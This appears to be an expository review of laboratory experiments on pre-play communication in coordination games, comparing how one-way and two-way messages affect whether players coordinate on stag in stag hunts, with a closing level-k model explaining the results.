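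The same feigned-ignorance model predicts that even free conversation will be useless in Chicken, a game like the battle of the sexes except that two players who both give way also do fairly well. Suppose each gets 2 when both give way, and the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists half the time and earns 1.5. A player asked to give way while the partner insists would get only 1 by agreeing, so they do better to ignore the request. Simultaneous announcements fail in Farrell's model for the same reason, because with a fallback of 1.5 nobody wants to announce "give way" and settle for 1.

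The extra payoff can therefore leave both players worse off. When giving way together paid nothing, they could agree on one of the two unequal outcomes and earn 2 each on average, if each was equally likely to get the better side. Now that giving way together pays 2, they can no longer rely on such an agreement, and each earns 1.5.

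## What one-way and two-way messages did in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, neither player has to accept the worse side of an agreement, so players exchanging messages should not deadlock for the reason Farrell gave. The obstacle to hunting stag together is each player's fear of hunting it alone.

### The 1992 experiment

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, set out the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues used in 1992:

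| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 800 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 800, 0 | 800, 800 |

Hare pays 800 whatever the partner does. Stag pays 1,000 if the partner also chooses stag and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the partner will choose stag. Against a partner who flips a coin, stag averages 500, which makes hare the risk-dominant action. A hare hunter also has no reason to mislead the partner, because the partner's choice does not affect the hare hunter's earnings, and later experiments showed that this matters a great deal.

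In their 1992 study, Cooper and colleagues ran the game without messages, with one-way messages and with two-way messages. Participants changed partners between plays, which Devetag and Ortmann think made good outcomes harder to reach. They point to an experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil on a related game without messages, in which pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium and pairs who kept changing did not.

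| Messages before play | Both hunt stag |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-way | 53% |
| Two-way | 91% |

Ellingsen and Östling report these averages, and Crawford gives almost the same figures. Cooper and colleagues describe the two-way exchange as always leading to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is a slight overstatement, since 91% of pairs reached it.

Players without messages mostly hunted hare, so the 0% does not reflect random choice. Devetag and Ortmann note that researchers use "coordination failure" both for missing every equilibrium and for settling on a poor one. Stag hunt players mainly failed in the second sense, while players in the battle of the sexes often failed in the first. In the stag hunt, messages therefore had to draw players away from a safe, stable outcome.

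Switching from hare to stag is risky because a player who switches alone gets nothing. With one-way messages, 47% of plays did not end with both players hunting stag. If both players hunted hare in all of those plays, the average payoff was 906. If one player hunted stag alone in all of them, it was 718, less than the 800 that two hare hunters get. The average equals 800 when lone stag hunts make up about 27% of all plays. The coordination rate alone therefore doesn't show that one-way messages left people better off. It does show this for two-way messages, since the average payoff is 946 even in the worst case.

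The 53% may also hide large differences between groups. Ellingsen and Östling report that behaviour varied substantially across sessions and infer that early rounds affected later choices. Because of the 80% threshold, small initial differences between groups could become large. If 85% of receivers in a group follow a "stag" message, senders do better to keep hunting stag, but if only 75% follow it, senders do better with hare. Once senders switch to hare, receivers have less reason to trust the next message.

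### Why one message is often not enough

If a sender announces "stag" and both players know that the message arrived, the receiver has reason to believe it, because the sender has nothing to gain by lying.

The sender, however, has learned nothing about the receiver. To hunt stag, the sender must be more than 80% sure that the receiver found the message convincing and will act on it. The receiver can work this out and may wonder whether the sender will choose hare instead. A sender who suspects that the receiver has this doubt has one more reason to choose hare. Both players understand the message and would like to carry it out, but each is unsure how confident the other is.

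Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, describe how a riskier equilibrium makes it harder for the listener to believe that the speaker means the message, and for the speaker to believe that it has worked.

The 1992 rates fit this account. If senders and receivers hunted stag equally often and independently, the 53% coordination rate with one-way messages means that each did so about 73% of the time, which is below the 80% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. The same calculation for two-way messages gives 95%, well above that threshold. This is only a rough check, since senders and receivers may well have hunted stag at different rates.

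When both players announce "stag" in a two-way exchange, each knows that the partner intends to play stag and has heard the same from them. With a one-way message, the sender has to guess how the partner reacted to it.

A two-way exchange needs both players to announce "stag", while a one-way message needs only one. If players hunt stag only after two matching announcements, a coordination rate of 91% requires each of them to announce "stag" at least 95% of the time. The two-way exchange is therefore more likely to fail at the message stage, but two matching messages are much more convincing than one. In 1992 the effect of more convincing messages was far larger than the effect of failures at the message stage.

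A player may doubt that a partner will hunt stag, even when the partner has much to gain from it. Ellingsen and Östling suggest that the player is unsure whether the partner will reason sensibly. They illustrate this with a game in which the first player can take a safe 10 or gamble on the second player. The gamble pays the first player 11 if the second player makes the right choice and 0 if not. The right choice always earns the second player one point more than the wrong one, so a first player who was certain of the second player's good sense would gamble without hearing anything. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to take the 10 anyway, and expect a message from the second player to change some of their minds.

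They offer this example as intuition, not data, but it helps explain the difference between one-way and two-way messages. Only the first player in this game faces a large loss, so only that player needs reassurance, and a single message to that player can provide it. In the stag hunt, both players risk ending up with nothing, so each needs to hear from the other.

### What players did after each pair of messages

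If this account is right, hearing "stag" should have little effect on a player who has not also said it. Clark and colleagues recorded the choices needed to check this. In two of their sessions at the University of Manchester, 40 people played the 1992 stag hunt for ten rounds, with a new partner and two-way messages before each round.

| Own announcement | Partner's announcement | Hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
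| Stag | Stag | 96% |
| Stag | Hare | 28% |
| Hare | Stag | 20% |
| Hare | Hare | 0% |

Players in the first and third rows heard the same message from their partners, but 96% of those in the first row hunted stag, compared with 20% in the third. A player who has announced "hare" knows that the partner has heard it and will probably choose hare to be safe. But part of the gap must come from the players themselves, since those who announced "hare" were presumably warier to begin with. An experimenter would have to assign the announcements at random to separate the two effects.

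A wish to keep one's word may have helped make stag hunting more common after two-way exchanges, but it was clearly too weak to produce the result on its own. Both players give their word in a two-way exchange, while only the sender does in a one-way exchange. People who dislike breaking their word would therefore hunt stag more often after a two-way exchange, even if their partner's message did not reassure them. But in the second row, most players who announced "stag" and heard "hare" then hunted hare.

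Overall, 92% of choices followed the rule of hunting stag if both players announced it and hare otherwise. This was also the best thing to do, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80% likely to hunt stag too. Partners hunted stag 96% of the time after two announcements of "stag", but only 20% or 28% of the time after mixed announcements.

Both players announced "stag" in 148 of the 200 plays, and both then hunted it in 137 of those. Most of the failures therefore came from pairs in which at least one player had not announced "stag". Across all rounds, the coordination rate was 70%, compared with 2% in sessions without messages.

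Hearing from everyone matters more as the number of players grows. Blume and Ortmann ran a version with groups of nine, where each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned an amount that depended on their own effort and the lowest in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. Choosing 1 guaranteed $0.70, and choosing 7 when somebody else had chosen 1 paid only $0.10. If a player is deciding between 1 and 7 and expects each of the others to choose one of those two, 7 earns more on average when the chance that all eight others choose it is above one half. If they choose independently, each of them has to be about 92% likely to choose 7.

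One speaker could do little about that, because the listeners would still know nothing about each other. Blume and Ortmann let all nine players send a message at the same time, then displayed how many had sent each number, and found that this helped groups reach the best equilibrium. Their experiment supports the idea that messages from everyone reassure players, but they did not test a single speaker, so they could not measure how much worse a message from one person would do. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review in which Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber conclude that large groups need messages from every member, and that everyone must know what the others sent.

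### A stag hunt with a cooperative strategy

Cooper and colleagues also tested a second type of game in 1992, in which two-way messages were much less reliable. Devetag and Ortmann describe it as a stag hunt with a third, cooperative action added. Players do well if both take this action, and in most versions from earlier work by Cooper's team they did better than in any equilibrium. But the action is dominated, meaning that some other action is better for a player whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

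An invented example shows why an action that nobody should choose might still matter:

| | Stag | Hare | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 800 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 800, 0 | 800, 800 | 1,200, 0 |
| Cooperate | 0, 0 | 0, 1,200 | 1,100, 1,100 |

Hare always earns more than cooperating, but suppose a player still thinks there is a 10% chance that the partner will cooperate. Hare then earns 840 on average, so stag is worth choosing only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 84%. Among partners who do not cooperate, more than 93% would have to hunt stag, compared with 80% if the player expected no one to cooperate.

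Different payoffs could instead lower the required share. It would fall to about 76% if stag hunters earned the 1,200 against a cooperator and hare hunters earned their usual 800.

The team had already seen this kind of effect without messages. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) found that changing the payoffs of a dominated action could change which equilibrium people reached. Their results fit a model in which players initially think their partner might be a cooperator, even though cooperating makes no sense for a player who cares only about their own payoff. Players generally did not choose the cooperative action themselves.

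When Cooper and colleagues added messages, players reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often with one-way messages than with none. Two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. One possible reason is that the third action, "cooperate", is attractive to announce, but players have no reason to carry it out. In the invented example, two players who both announce "cooperate" have agreed on the best outcome for the pair, but each can then earn 1,200 instead of 1,100 by hunting hare. If one announces "cooperate" and the other "stag", they have no agreement. A lone sender who announces "stag" avoids both problems. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require looking at what players announced and what they did next.

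Whatever its cause, this result limits how widely the usual summary of the 1992 paper applies, that two-way messages work best when players want the same equilibrium. In both types of game, players agree on which equilibrium is best, and aiming for it is risky. The rise from 53% to 91% comes from a game with only two actions, where players could announce only the equilibrium they both wanted or the safe alternative.

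### Conflict and confidence

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross brought their findings together in *Alternative Institutions for Resolving Coordination Problems* (1994), where they compared messages with outside options like those in their 1993 experiment. They concluded that neither remedy solves every coordination problem and that the right one depends on whether the problem is conflict or a lack of confidence.

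In games of conflict such as the battle of the sexes, players need an asymmetry. A one-way message provides one, and so does giving one player an outside option, even one that should make no difference to play. Players in the stag hunt don't need an asymmetry because nobody has to give way. They need confidence, and the team found that only two-way messages built enough of it.

Only two-way messages brought players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium nearly every time, but one-way messages still raised its frequency from 0% to 53%. The rule that coordination games need two-way messages describes the simple stag hunt better than the game with a cooperative strategy. *Alternative Institutions for Resolving Coordination Problems* calls for a more precise account of how games of conflict differ from games of coordination.

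In his 1998 survey, Crawford argues that one-way messages work much better when players must break the symmetry between them to reach a good outcome. When they don't have to, as in the stag hunts he reviews, messages mainly provide reassurance, and two-way exchanges do this best.

The two ways of classifying the games usually agree, but they differ when a phone call drops and both people want to resume it. One should ring back and the other should wait, and neither cares which. Since they have no conflict, the 1994 account would seem to treat this as a matter of confidence and recommend a two-way exchange. But they are in identical positions and have to do different things, so on Crawford's account a one-way message should work better. Farrell's models support Crawford here, predicting that one-way messages would always succeed, while a single round of simultaneous announcements would succeed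 75% of the time because both people might offer to ring.

The results from the game with a cooperative strategy are harder to explain with Crawford's version. Players in that game can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium by choosing the same action, so they have no symmetry to break, yet two-way messages did not reliably help them.

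## When a stated intention to hunt the stag is believed

A message can reassure only a listener who believes it. In a 1990 paper, Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts the listener has no reason to believe a stated intention to hunt stag, so two players who agree to hunt stag learn nothing about each other's plans from the agreement. Economists have since tested his argument with several sets of payoffs, and two of their experiments found the opposite of the 1992 ranking of one-way and two-way messages.

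### Aumann's objection and the reply

Aumann's example has the same payoffs as the first stag hunt above. A sender who has decided on hare still gains a point if the receiver hunts stag, so they have a reason to announce "stag". A sender who has decided on stag makes the same announcement. The receiver therefore learns only that the sender wants them to hunt stag, which was already clear from the payoffs.

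Suppose a receiver initially believes that 60% of senders intend to hunt stag. If every sender announces "stag", hearing it leaves that estimate at 60%, below the 87.5% that makes stag the better choice. If all hare hunters announced "hare" instead, hearing "stag" would raise the estimate to 100%. The receiver should follow a "stag" message only if no more than about one in five hare hunters sends it.

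Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do a lot to help the players coordinate on stag. Farrell had given a reason in 1988. He wrote that Aumann's argument is compelling if the sender chooses an action before the message, but that the sender might choose the message first. Because the message is self-committing, a sender who has announced "stag" and expects the receiver to believe it has a reason to hunt the stag.

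Charness considers both views internally consistent, since which one holds depends on what the players believe about messages. If senders think that more than seven in eight receivers will follow a "stag" message, they do best to hunt stag, so receivers are right to follow it. If senders expect fewer to follow, they do best to hunt hare while still announcing "stag", so receivers are right to ignore the message.

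The objection is weaker in the 1992 game, where a hare hunter gains nothing by lying, so even a slight dislike of lying makes the message informative. In Aumann's game, the dislike of lying has to outweigh the extra point a successful lie earns.

### Three stag hunts in Manchester

Clark and colleagues compared the 1992 payoffs with Aumann-type payoffs, and later added a third game in which a hare hunter has a positive reason to be honest. In each of the three games, a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

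| Game | Both hunt stag | Hare against a stag hunter | Both hunt hare | Confidence needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 payoffs | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 80% |
| Aumann's type | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Third game | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 75% |

For each of the first two games, they ran two sessions with two-way messages and two without. They ran half of these sessions in 1994 and half in 1996 to check whether the results would repeat, which they did.

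Without messages, people played the two games in much the same way. Two-way messages raised the coordination rate from 2% to 70% with the 1992 payoffs, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% with Aumann's.

Players announced "stag" about as often with Aumann's payoffs (81% of announcements) as with the 1992 payoffs (86%). With Aumann's payoffs, both players announced "stag" in 130 of the 200 plays, but both then hunted it in only 32 of those 130. With the 1992 payoffs, both hunted it in 137 of the 148 plays in which both had announced it.

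Many players in the 1992 game who announced "stag" and then hunted hare had a good reason, since 75% of them had just heard their partner announce "hare". With Aumann's payoffs, the figure was 26%. The rest had heard "stag" and hunted hare anyway. Some may have planned this from the start, while others may have meant what they said and then lost their nerve, but their choices alone don't show which. A successful lie was worth only 200 points, or about 14 pence, so greed is unlikely to be the only motive, and a player who hunts hare mainly gains safety.

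Messages left players slightly worse off in this game, where the average payoff works out at 649 points without messages and 638 with them. The share of plays in which one player hunted stag and the other hare rose from 27% to 47%, because messages led some players to hunt stag, but too few of their partners did the same. In the 1992 game, messages raised the average payoff from 684 to 886.

Part of the contrast could come from the higher confidence a player needs to hunt the stag with Aumann's payoffs, 87.5% instead of 80%, but the difference is small and had no visible effect when players could not talk. After both players announced "stag", about half of the players with Aumann's payoffs hunted it, far too few to meet either threshold.

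In the third game, a hare hunter does better if the partner hunts hare too, so nobody who plans to hunt hare has a reason to say "stag". Players mostly believed a "stag" message, and 84% of them hunted stag after both had announced it. But only about half of the announcements were "stag", and both players hunted stag in just 19 of 100 plays. Many used their messages to agree on hare, which paid a safe 900 each. Clark and colleagues calculated that, given how people responded to messages, announcing "hare" was the better choice. They estimated that announcing "stag" would have been better if two hare hunters had earned less than about 850 each.

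### One-way messages in Barcelona

Charness found far more trust in a game like Aumann's. He used the two versions already described and a third in which a lone stag hunter got 10. Across all three, both players hunted stag in 86% of plays with a one-way message and in 16% without messages.

The amount of risk made little difference to the coordination rate with messages. The rate was 84% when players needed to be two-thirds confident that their partner would hunt the stag for it to be worth hunting, 88% when they needed to be six-sevenths confident, and 86% when they needed to be seven-eighths confident. These results fit poorly with a 1998 theory by Andreas Blume, in which one-way messages work reliably only if the better equilibrium is not too risky.

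Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to test whether senders felt bound by what they had written. Senders announced that they would cooperate in 71 of 90 plays, but they kept their word in only 7 of those 71. The same kind of written message that worked in the stag hunt had almost no effect when senders had a clear reason to break their word.

Charness then ran his one-way procedure with the payoffs from the Manchester game of Aumann's type. Senders announced "stag" in all 120 plays, so receivers could not tell which senders meant it, as Aumann had argued. Even so, senders hunted stag 89% of the time and receivers 92% of the time, and both hunted stag in 84% of plays.

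The message seems to have changed what people did. It cannot have revealed which senders planned to hunt stag, since they all sent the same one. Senders expected receivers to follow the message, so hunting stag became the senders' better choice, and receivers expected senders to reason this way. The margin was thin, because receivers needed to be 87.5% sure that the sender would hunt stag, and 89% of senders did.

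Aumann was also right that senders who hunt hare would announce "stag". All 13 senders who hunted hare with these payoffs had done so. With the 1992 payoffs, where senders gain nothing by lying, only 3 of 23 hare hunters had. His prediction still failed in Barcelona because so few senders hunted hare.

### When the sender acts first

Farrell's reply depends on the sender choosing the message before the action. Charness tested this by having senders fill in their decision sheet before they received the message form, and he told everyone the order. In theory the order should not matter, since the sender learns nothing between the two decisions and the receiver still gets the message before choosing.

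The order of the message and the action had a large effect on coordination. In the version of the game used for this test, the coordination rate was 88% when the message came first, 38% when the action came first and 13% without messages.

Hare hunters were about equally honest in both orders. When the action came first, 63 of the 95 senders who had chosen hare (66%) announced "stag". When the message came first, 19 of 30 did (63%), across all three versions. But far more senders hunted hare when the action came first (53%) than when the message did (9%). This fits Farrell's account well. People who begin by announcing "stag" mostly go on to hunt it, while people who must act first choose before they have said anything that might give them confidence.

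The overall 38% combines six groups that behaved very differently in this condition. Two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. After a "stag" message, players in one group hunted stag every time, while players in another did so 3 times out of 46. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) suggests that acting first may have brought trust in messages close to the critical level, with some groups ending up above it and others below.

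With so few groups, it is hard to tell whether messages still helped. The most cautious test, which counts each group as one observation, shows a difference between the two orders but none between acting first and having no messages. Less cautious tests show that messages still helped somewhat.

### Words and past actions in Pittsburgh

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared one-way messages with another source of reassurance, knowing the partner's choice in the previous round. In their stag hunt, a player who chose hare always earned 55, as in the 1992 game. Two stag hunters earned 70 each and a lone stag hunter earned 10, so stag was the better choice for a player who was more than 75% sure that the partner would also choose it.

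Ellingsen and Östling give the coordination rate in this experiment as 84% with one-way messages and 61% without, but those figures are the shares of individual players who hunted stag. Duffy and Feltovich's counts imply that both players hunted stag in about 76% of plays with messages and 36% without. Messages therefore raised coordination by about 40 percentage points, rather than the 23 suggested by the usual figures. The 76% slightly understates coordination with messages, because it includes the first of the ten rounds, when players sent none.

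Receivers hunted stag 98% of the time after hearing "stag", and senders did so 92% of the time after announcing it. When one player instead saw the other's previous action, both players hunted stag in about 59% of plays. Announcements matched the sender's next action 89% of the time, while previous actions matched the next one 80% of the time.

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiments, words were a better guide than past actions in the stag hunt, while past actions were the better guide in a prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. They had predicted this from the sender's incentives, since a hare hunter in their stag hunt has no reason to lie. But they ran only three sessions of the stag hunt in each condition, and the difference in coordination between words and past actions was not statistically significant.

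### How a few false messages can undo trust

Most of these experiments used either one-way or two-way messages, but Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, used both. According to Ellingsen and Östling, the coordination rate was 52% with one-way messages and 34% with two-way messages. The rate was therefore 18 percentage points higher with one-way messages, whereas in 1992 it was 38 points higher with two-way messages.

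As the reassurance account predicts, most of the players announced "stag" and then hunted it if their partner had announced it too. But a significant minority misstated their intentions. In some sessions with such players, Burton and colleagues saw people settle into announcing "stag" and hunting hare.

Aumann's payoffs can illustrate how a minority could have this effect. Suppose one player in five always announces "stag" but hunts hare, while the others hunt stag whenever both players have announced it. After both players announce "stag", a truthful player has an 80% chance of facing a partner who will hunt stag. Hunting stag then yields 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 on average, while hunting hare yields 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8.

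Truthful players who notice this will switch to hare but keep announcing "stag", because a hare hunter still does better if the partner believes the announcement. Each switch makes the message less reliable, until all the players announce "stag", hunt hare and earn 7. Nobody can then gain by being the only one to change. The players who misstated their intentions from the start also lose, since they earned 7.8 while others still trusted them.

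If only one player in ten misstates their intentions, hunting stag earns 8.1 and hunting hare earns 7.9. Players therefore have reason to keep believing the messages, and the untruthful players would earn more by hunting stag too. Hare earns more once over one in eight players are untruthful, so two sessions that start with almost the same mix of players can have opposite outcomes.

Ellingsen and Östling report that behaviour varied substantially between sessions in this experiment, as it had in 1992, which makes the averages difficult to interpret. If sessions tend to end near either 90% or zero, a gap of 18 points could arise because one session in five went the other way. The 2005 result is good evidence that two-way exchange is not always better, but much weaker evidence that one-way messages are better in general.

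Two-way messages might also be more prone to this kind of decline. Both players make an announcement in every round, so someone who habitually misstates their intentions does so twice as often as under one-way messages, where they are the sender only half the time. Their partners would then have more broken announcements to learn from. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require round-by-round data from both conditions.

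### A second reversal

Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found a larger gap in the same direction. She recruited 136 people through the online research platform Prolific and had them play 15 rounds with changing partners. In a stag hunt with equal payoffs for both players, the coordination rate over the last five rounds was 20% without messages, 90% with one-way messages and 51% with a two-way exchange. The rate was thus 39 percentage points higher with one-way messages than with a two-way exchange, a difference almost equal in size to the 1992 result but opposite in direction.

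Here the two-way exchange failed mostly because the two players often didn't both announce "stag". With one-way messages, 92% of senders announced "stag", and both players then followed the message at least 98% of the time. With a two-way exchange, both players announced "stag" in only 62% of pairs. Players hunted stag only after two such announcements, so the other 38% of pairs had little chance of coordinating on it.

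The same breakdown is possible for several of the other experiments:

| Experiment | Messages | Everyone who could speak announced "stag" | Both then hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, own payoffs | One-way | 95% | 90% |
| Charness, Manchester payoffs of Aumann's type | One-way | 100% | 84% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | One-way | 92% | 98% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | Two-way | 62% | At most 82% |
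| Clark and colleagues, 1992 payoffs | Two-way | 74% | 93% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's type | Two-way | 65% | 25% |

If each player announces "stag" 90% of the time, both announce it only 81% of the time. Two-way messages therefore do better than one-way messages only if the second announcement makes the players much more likely to hunt stag. In Agranov's one-way condition, players already hunted stag 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

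Practice should reduce the loss. In the Manchester sessions of the first two games, the share of "stag" announcements rose from 66% in the first round to 88% in the fourth and then stayed there. If partners announced independently, this rise would have increased the share of pairs in which both announced "stag" from 44% to 77%. But Agranov's figures come from the end of her sessions, so inexperience cannot explain them.

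Each condition in her experiment had only about 20 participants, who kept meeting one another, so a single group that settled early on hare or stag could have changed the rate a lot.

### Unequal gains and reasons

Agranov also ran a version in which only one player stood to gain from hunting stag together, though the pair's total payoff from doing so was unchanged. The coordination rate fell to 2% without messages, 27% with one-way messages and 28% with two-way messages, so the gap between the two kinds of messages nearly disappeared.

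Senders announced "stag" much less often than in the equal game. Distrust was not the main problem, since both players followed a one-way message at least 80% of the time. Senders who had nothing to gain from announcing "stag" did so 48% of the time, but surprisingly, those who would have gained did so only 38% of the time. They may have thought it unfair to ask, or expected the partner to refuse. Either way, this game combines the need for reassurance with some of the conflict found in the battle of the sexes, and neither kind of message resolved both.

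In *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, Dugar and Shahriar (2018) found that stating an intention did not improve coordination over silence, even in stag hunts. Coordination did improve when players could write whatever they liked, and most of them gave a reason for choosing the better action. To test whether these reasons caused the improvement, Dugar and Shahriar ran another condition in which players could send only a fixed statement of intention and a fixed message giving a reason. Players coordinated as well in this condition as they did with free writing.

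Aumann's argument applies to reasons as much as to stated intentions. A hare hunter who wants the partner to hunt stag can just as easily point out that both would earn more if they both hunted stag, so the reasons probably did not work by separating honest players from dishonest ones. They may instead have reassured players that the partner understood the game. Someone who has not thought about the payoffs could say "I will hunt stag", but a player who explains why stag is better for both has shown that they understand the benefit.

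### Is a two-way exchange necessary?

The rates below are the shares of plays in which both players hunted stag. A dash means that there is no rate to compare.

| Experiment | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (1992) | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues, 1992 payoffs | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's type | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, third game | – | – | 19% |
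| Charness, own payoffs | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, action chosen before message | 13% | 38% | – |
| Charness, 1992 payoffs | – | 72% | – |
| Charness, Manchester payoffs of Aumann's type | – | 84% | – |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 36% | 76% | – |
| Burton and colleagues | – | 52% | 34% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, unequal payoffs | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Even when both players have the same payoffs, two-way exchanges lead to the better equilibrium at rates ranging from 18.5% to 91%. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, therefore overstate the earlier findings when they say that players regularly reach this equilibrium if they have to exchange free messages. Agranov's survey chapter, *Communication in Games*, fits the table better because it describes one-way messages as highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs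 and two-way exchanges as less consistent from study to study.

Pairs don't need two-way messages to coordinate on the stag. With one-way messages, at least 72% of pairs hunted the stag together in Barcelona, in Pittsburgh and on Prolific when the sender spoke before acting and both players had the same payoffs. Of the three direct comparisons with equal payoffs, two-way messages did better only in the 1992 experiment.

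Some of the large advantage of two-way messages also depends on which rounds are counted. The 1992 rates come from the last 11 of 22 rounds. Charness obtained the full data and found that the rate with one-way messages was 65% in the first 11 rounds, before it fell to 53%. His own experiment, with the same payoffs and ten rounds, produced a rate of 72%, which is not far from the earlier 65% and almost identical to the 70% that the Manchester players reached with two-way messages over ten rounds of the same game.

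The comparison between the two cities is very different with Aumann's payoffs, where one-way messages in Barcelona produced a rate of 84% and two-way messages in Manchester produced 18.5%. The type of message may explain some of this gap, but Charness lists other possible reasons. His participants wrote on paper while those in Manchester used computers, and students in the two places may have had different expectations about what others would do. The Barcelona students were also somewhat more willing to hunt stag without any messages, but that difference is far too small to explain the 65-point gap.

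The case for a two-way exchange is strongest when nearly everyone will announce "stag", agreements are trustworthy, and a single message leaves the sender too unsure of the receiver to risk playing stag. The 1992 game met these conditions by the later rounds. In Charness's games, a single message was so convincing that a second could have added little. With each player announcing "stag" 95% of the time, a two-way exchange would have produced a coordination rate of about 90% even if every pair had kept its agreement, compared with the 86% achieved with one message.

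None of these experiments tested both one-way and two-way messages under both the 1992 payoffs and payoffs of Aumann's type. Such a test would show whether the hare hunter's incentive to lie makes two-way messages go from better to worse than one-way messages. It would need many separate groups, because a few untruthful players can decide the outcome of a whole session.

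## How limited strategic reasoning explains both results

Farrell's models suit the battle of the sexes better than the stag hunt. They explain why players who want different outcomes often deadlock, but they also imply that one announcement of "stag" should be enough to get both players to hunt stag. In 1992, only 53% of pairs did so after a one-way message. Listing the possible equilibria doesn't help either, because the stag hunt has the same two sensible equilibria with one-way and two-way messages, as Crawford notes in his 2017 talk. In one, the players announce and hunt stag, and in the other they announce and hunt hare.

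Ellingsen and Östling explain both results by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead and expect their partner to think one step less.

### The level-k model

A level-0 player picks an action at random and sticks to it, whatever the partner announces. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is level-0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is level-1, and so on. Everyone from level 1 up understands the payoffs and responds sensibly to what they expect, but they may be wrong about their partner's level. For example, a level-2 player never considers that the partner might also be level-2.

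Crawford (2008) explains in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* that level-0 players exist mainly as level-1 players' idea of other people. Researchers estimate that most real players are level 1 or 2, with perhaps some at level 3.

Adding messages to the model requires a few more rules. Players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. Level-0 players don't understand the payoffs, so they never see a reason to lie and always tell the truth. Players who don't yet know what they will do announce an action at random. If a player hears a message that the kind of partner they expect would never send, they assume it came from the next level down that might have sent it.

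### The stag hunt, level by level

Without messages, a level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random and therefore hunts hare, the risk-dominant action. A level-2 player expects the partner to hunt hare and does the same, as do players at all higher levels.

With a one-way message, a level-1 sender expects the receiver to act at random whatever the message, so the sender still prefers hare and truthfully announces it. A level-1 receiver believes the announcement and chooses the same action. A level-2 sender expects a level-1 receiver, who will match either announcement. With payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, announcing and hunting stag earns the sender 9, announcing stag but hunting hare earns 8, and announcing and hunting hare earns 7. The level-2 sender therefore announces stag and hunts it.

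A level-2 receiver expects a level-1 sender to say "hare". If the message is "stag" instead, the receiver assumes it is a level-0 player's truthful announcement and hunts stag. Everyone above level 2 behaves the same way, so the sender's level determines the outcome.

This also lets the model avoid Aumann's objection, because a sender who is certain of being believed does better by hunting stag than by lying.

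In a two-way exchange, a level-1 player expects their partner to be truthful and plans to match whatever the partner announces. Since the player doesn't yet know what that will be, they choose their own announcement at random. A level-2 player expects their partner to follow the message they receive, so the level-2 player announces "stag" and hunts stag even after hearing "hare". Players at higher levels do the same.

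Suppose two level-1 players meet. A quarter of the time both announce "stag" and hunt stag, and a quarter of the time both announce "hare" and hunt hare. In the remaining half, one announces "stag" and the other "hare". Each then switches to match the other's announcement, so they still hunt different animals.

| Pair | One-way message | Two-way exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | Both hunt hare | Both stag 25%, both hare 25%, mismatched 50% |
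| One level 1, one level 2 or higher | Both hunt hare if the sender is level 1, otherwise stag | Both hunt stag |
| Both level 2 or higher | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag |

The difference between one-way and two-way messages therefore comes entirely from level-1 players. A level-1 sender in a one-way exchange receives no message to reassure them, so they play hare. In a two-way exchange, the same player hears "stag" from a more confident partner and plays stag too.

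The model may also explain why larger groups need messages from every member. In a game where the lowest effort determines what everyone earns, level-1 players match the lowest effort anyone has announced. Players at level 2 or higher know this, so they announce the highest effort and provide it if all the others have announced it too. Ellingsen and Östling explain that this reasoning fails if one member can't send a message, because a level-1 player then has no idea what that member will do.

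### When a two-way exchange pays more

Two-way messages always lead more pairs to hunt stag together than one-way messages do, but they can also leave one player hunting stag alone and earning nothing. If all players are at level 1, 2 or 3, whether two-way messages give a higher average payoff depends on *p*, the share at level 1.

With a one-way message, pairs earn 7 each when the sender is level 1 and 9 each otherwise. The average is 7*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 2*p*.

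With a two-way exchange, everyone earns 9 unless two level-1 players meet, which happens with probability *p*². These players are equally likely to end up in any of the four cells of the payoff table, so they average (9 + 8 + 7 + 0)/4 = 6. The overall average is therefore 9 − 3*p*².

The two-way exchange yields more points when 3*p*² is less than 2*p*, that is, when *p* is below 2/3. Its largest advantage is a third of a point, when one player in three is level 1. If everyone is level 1, it yields one point less.

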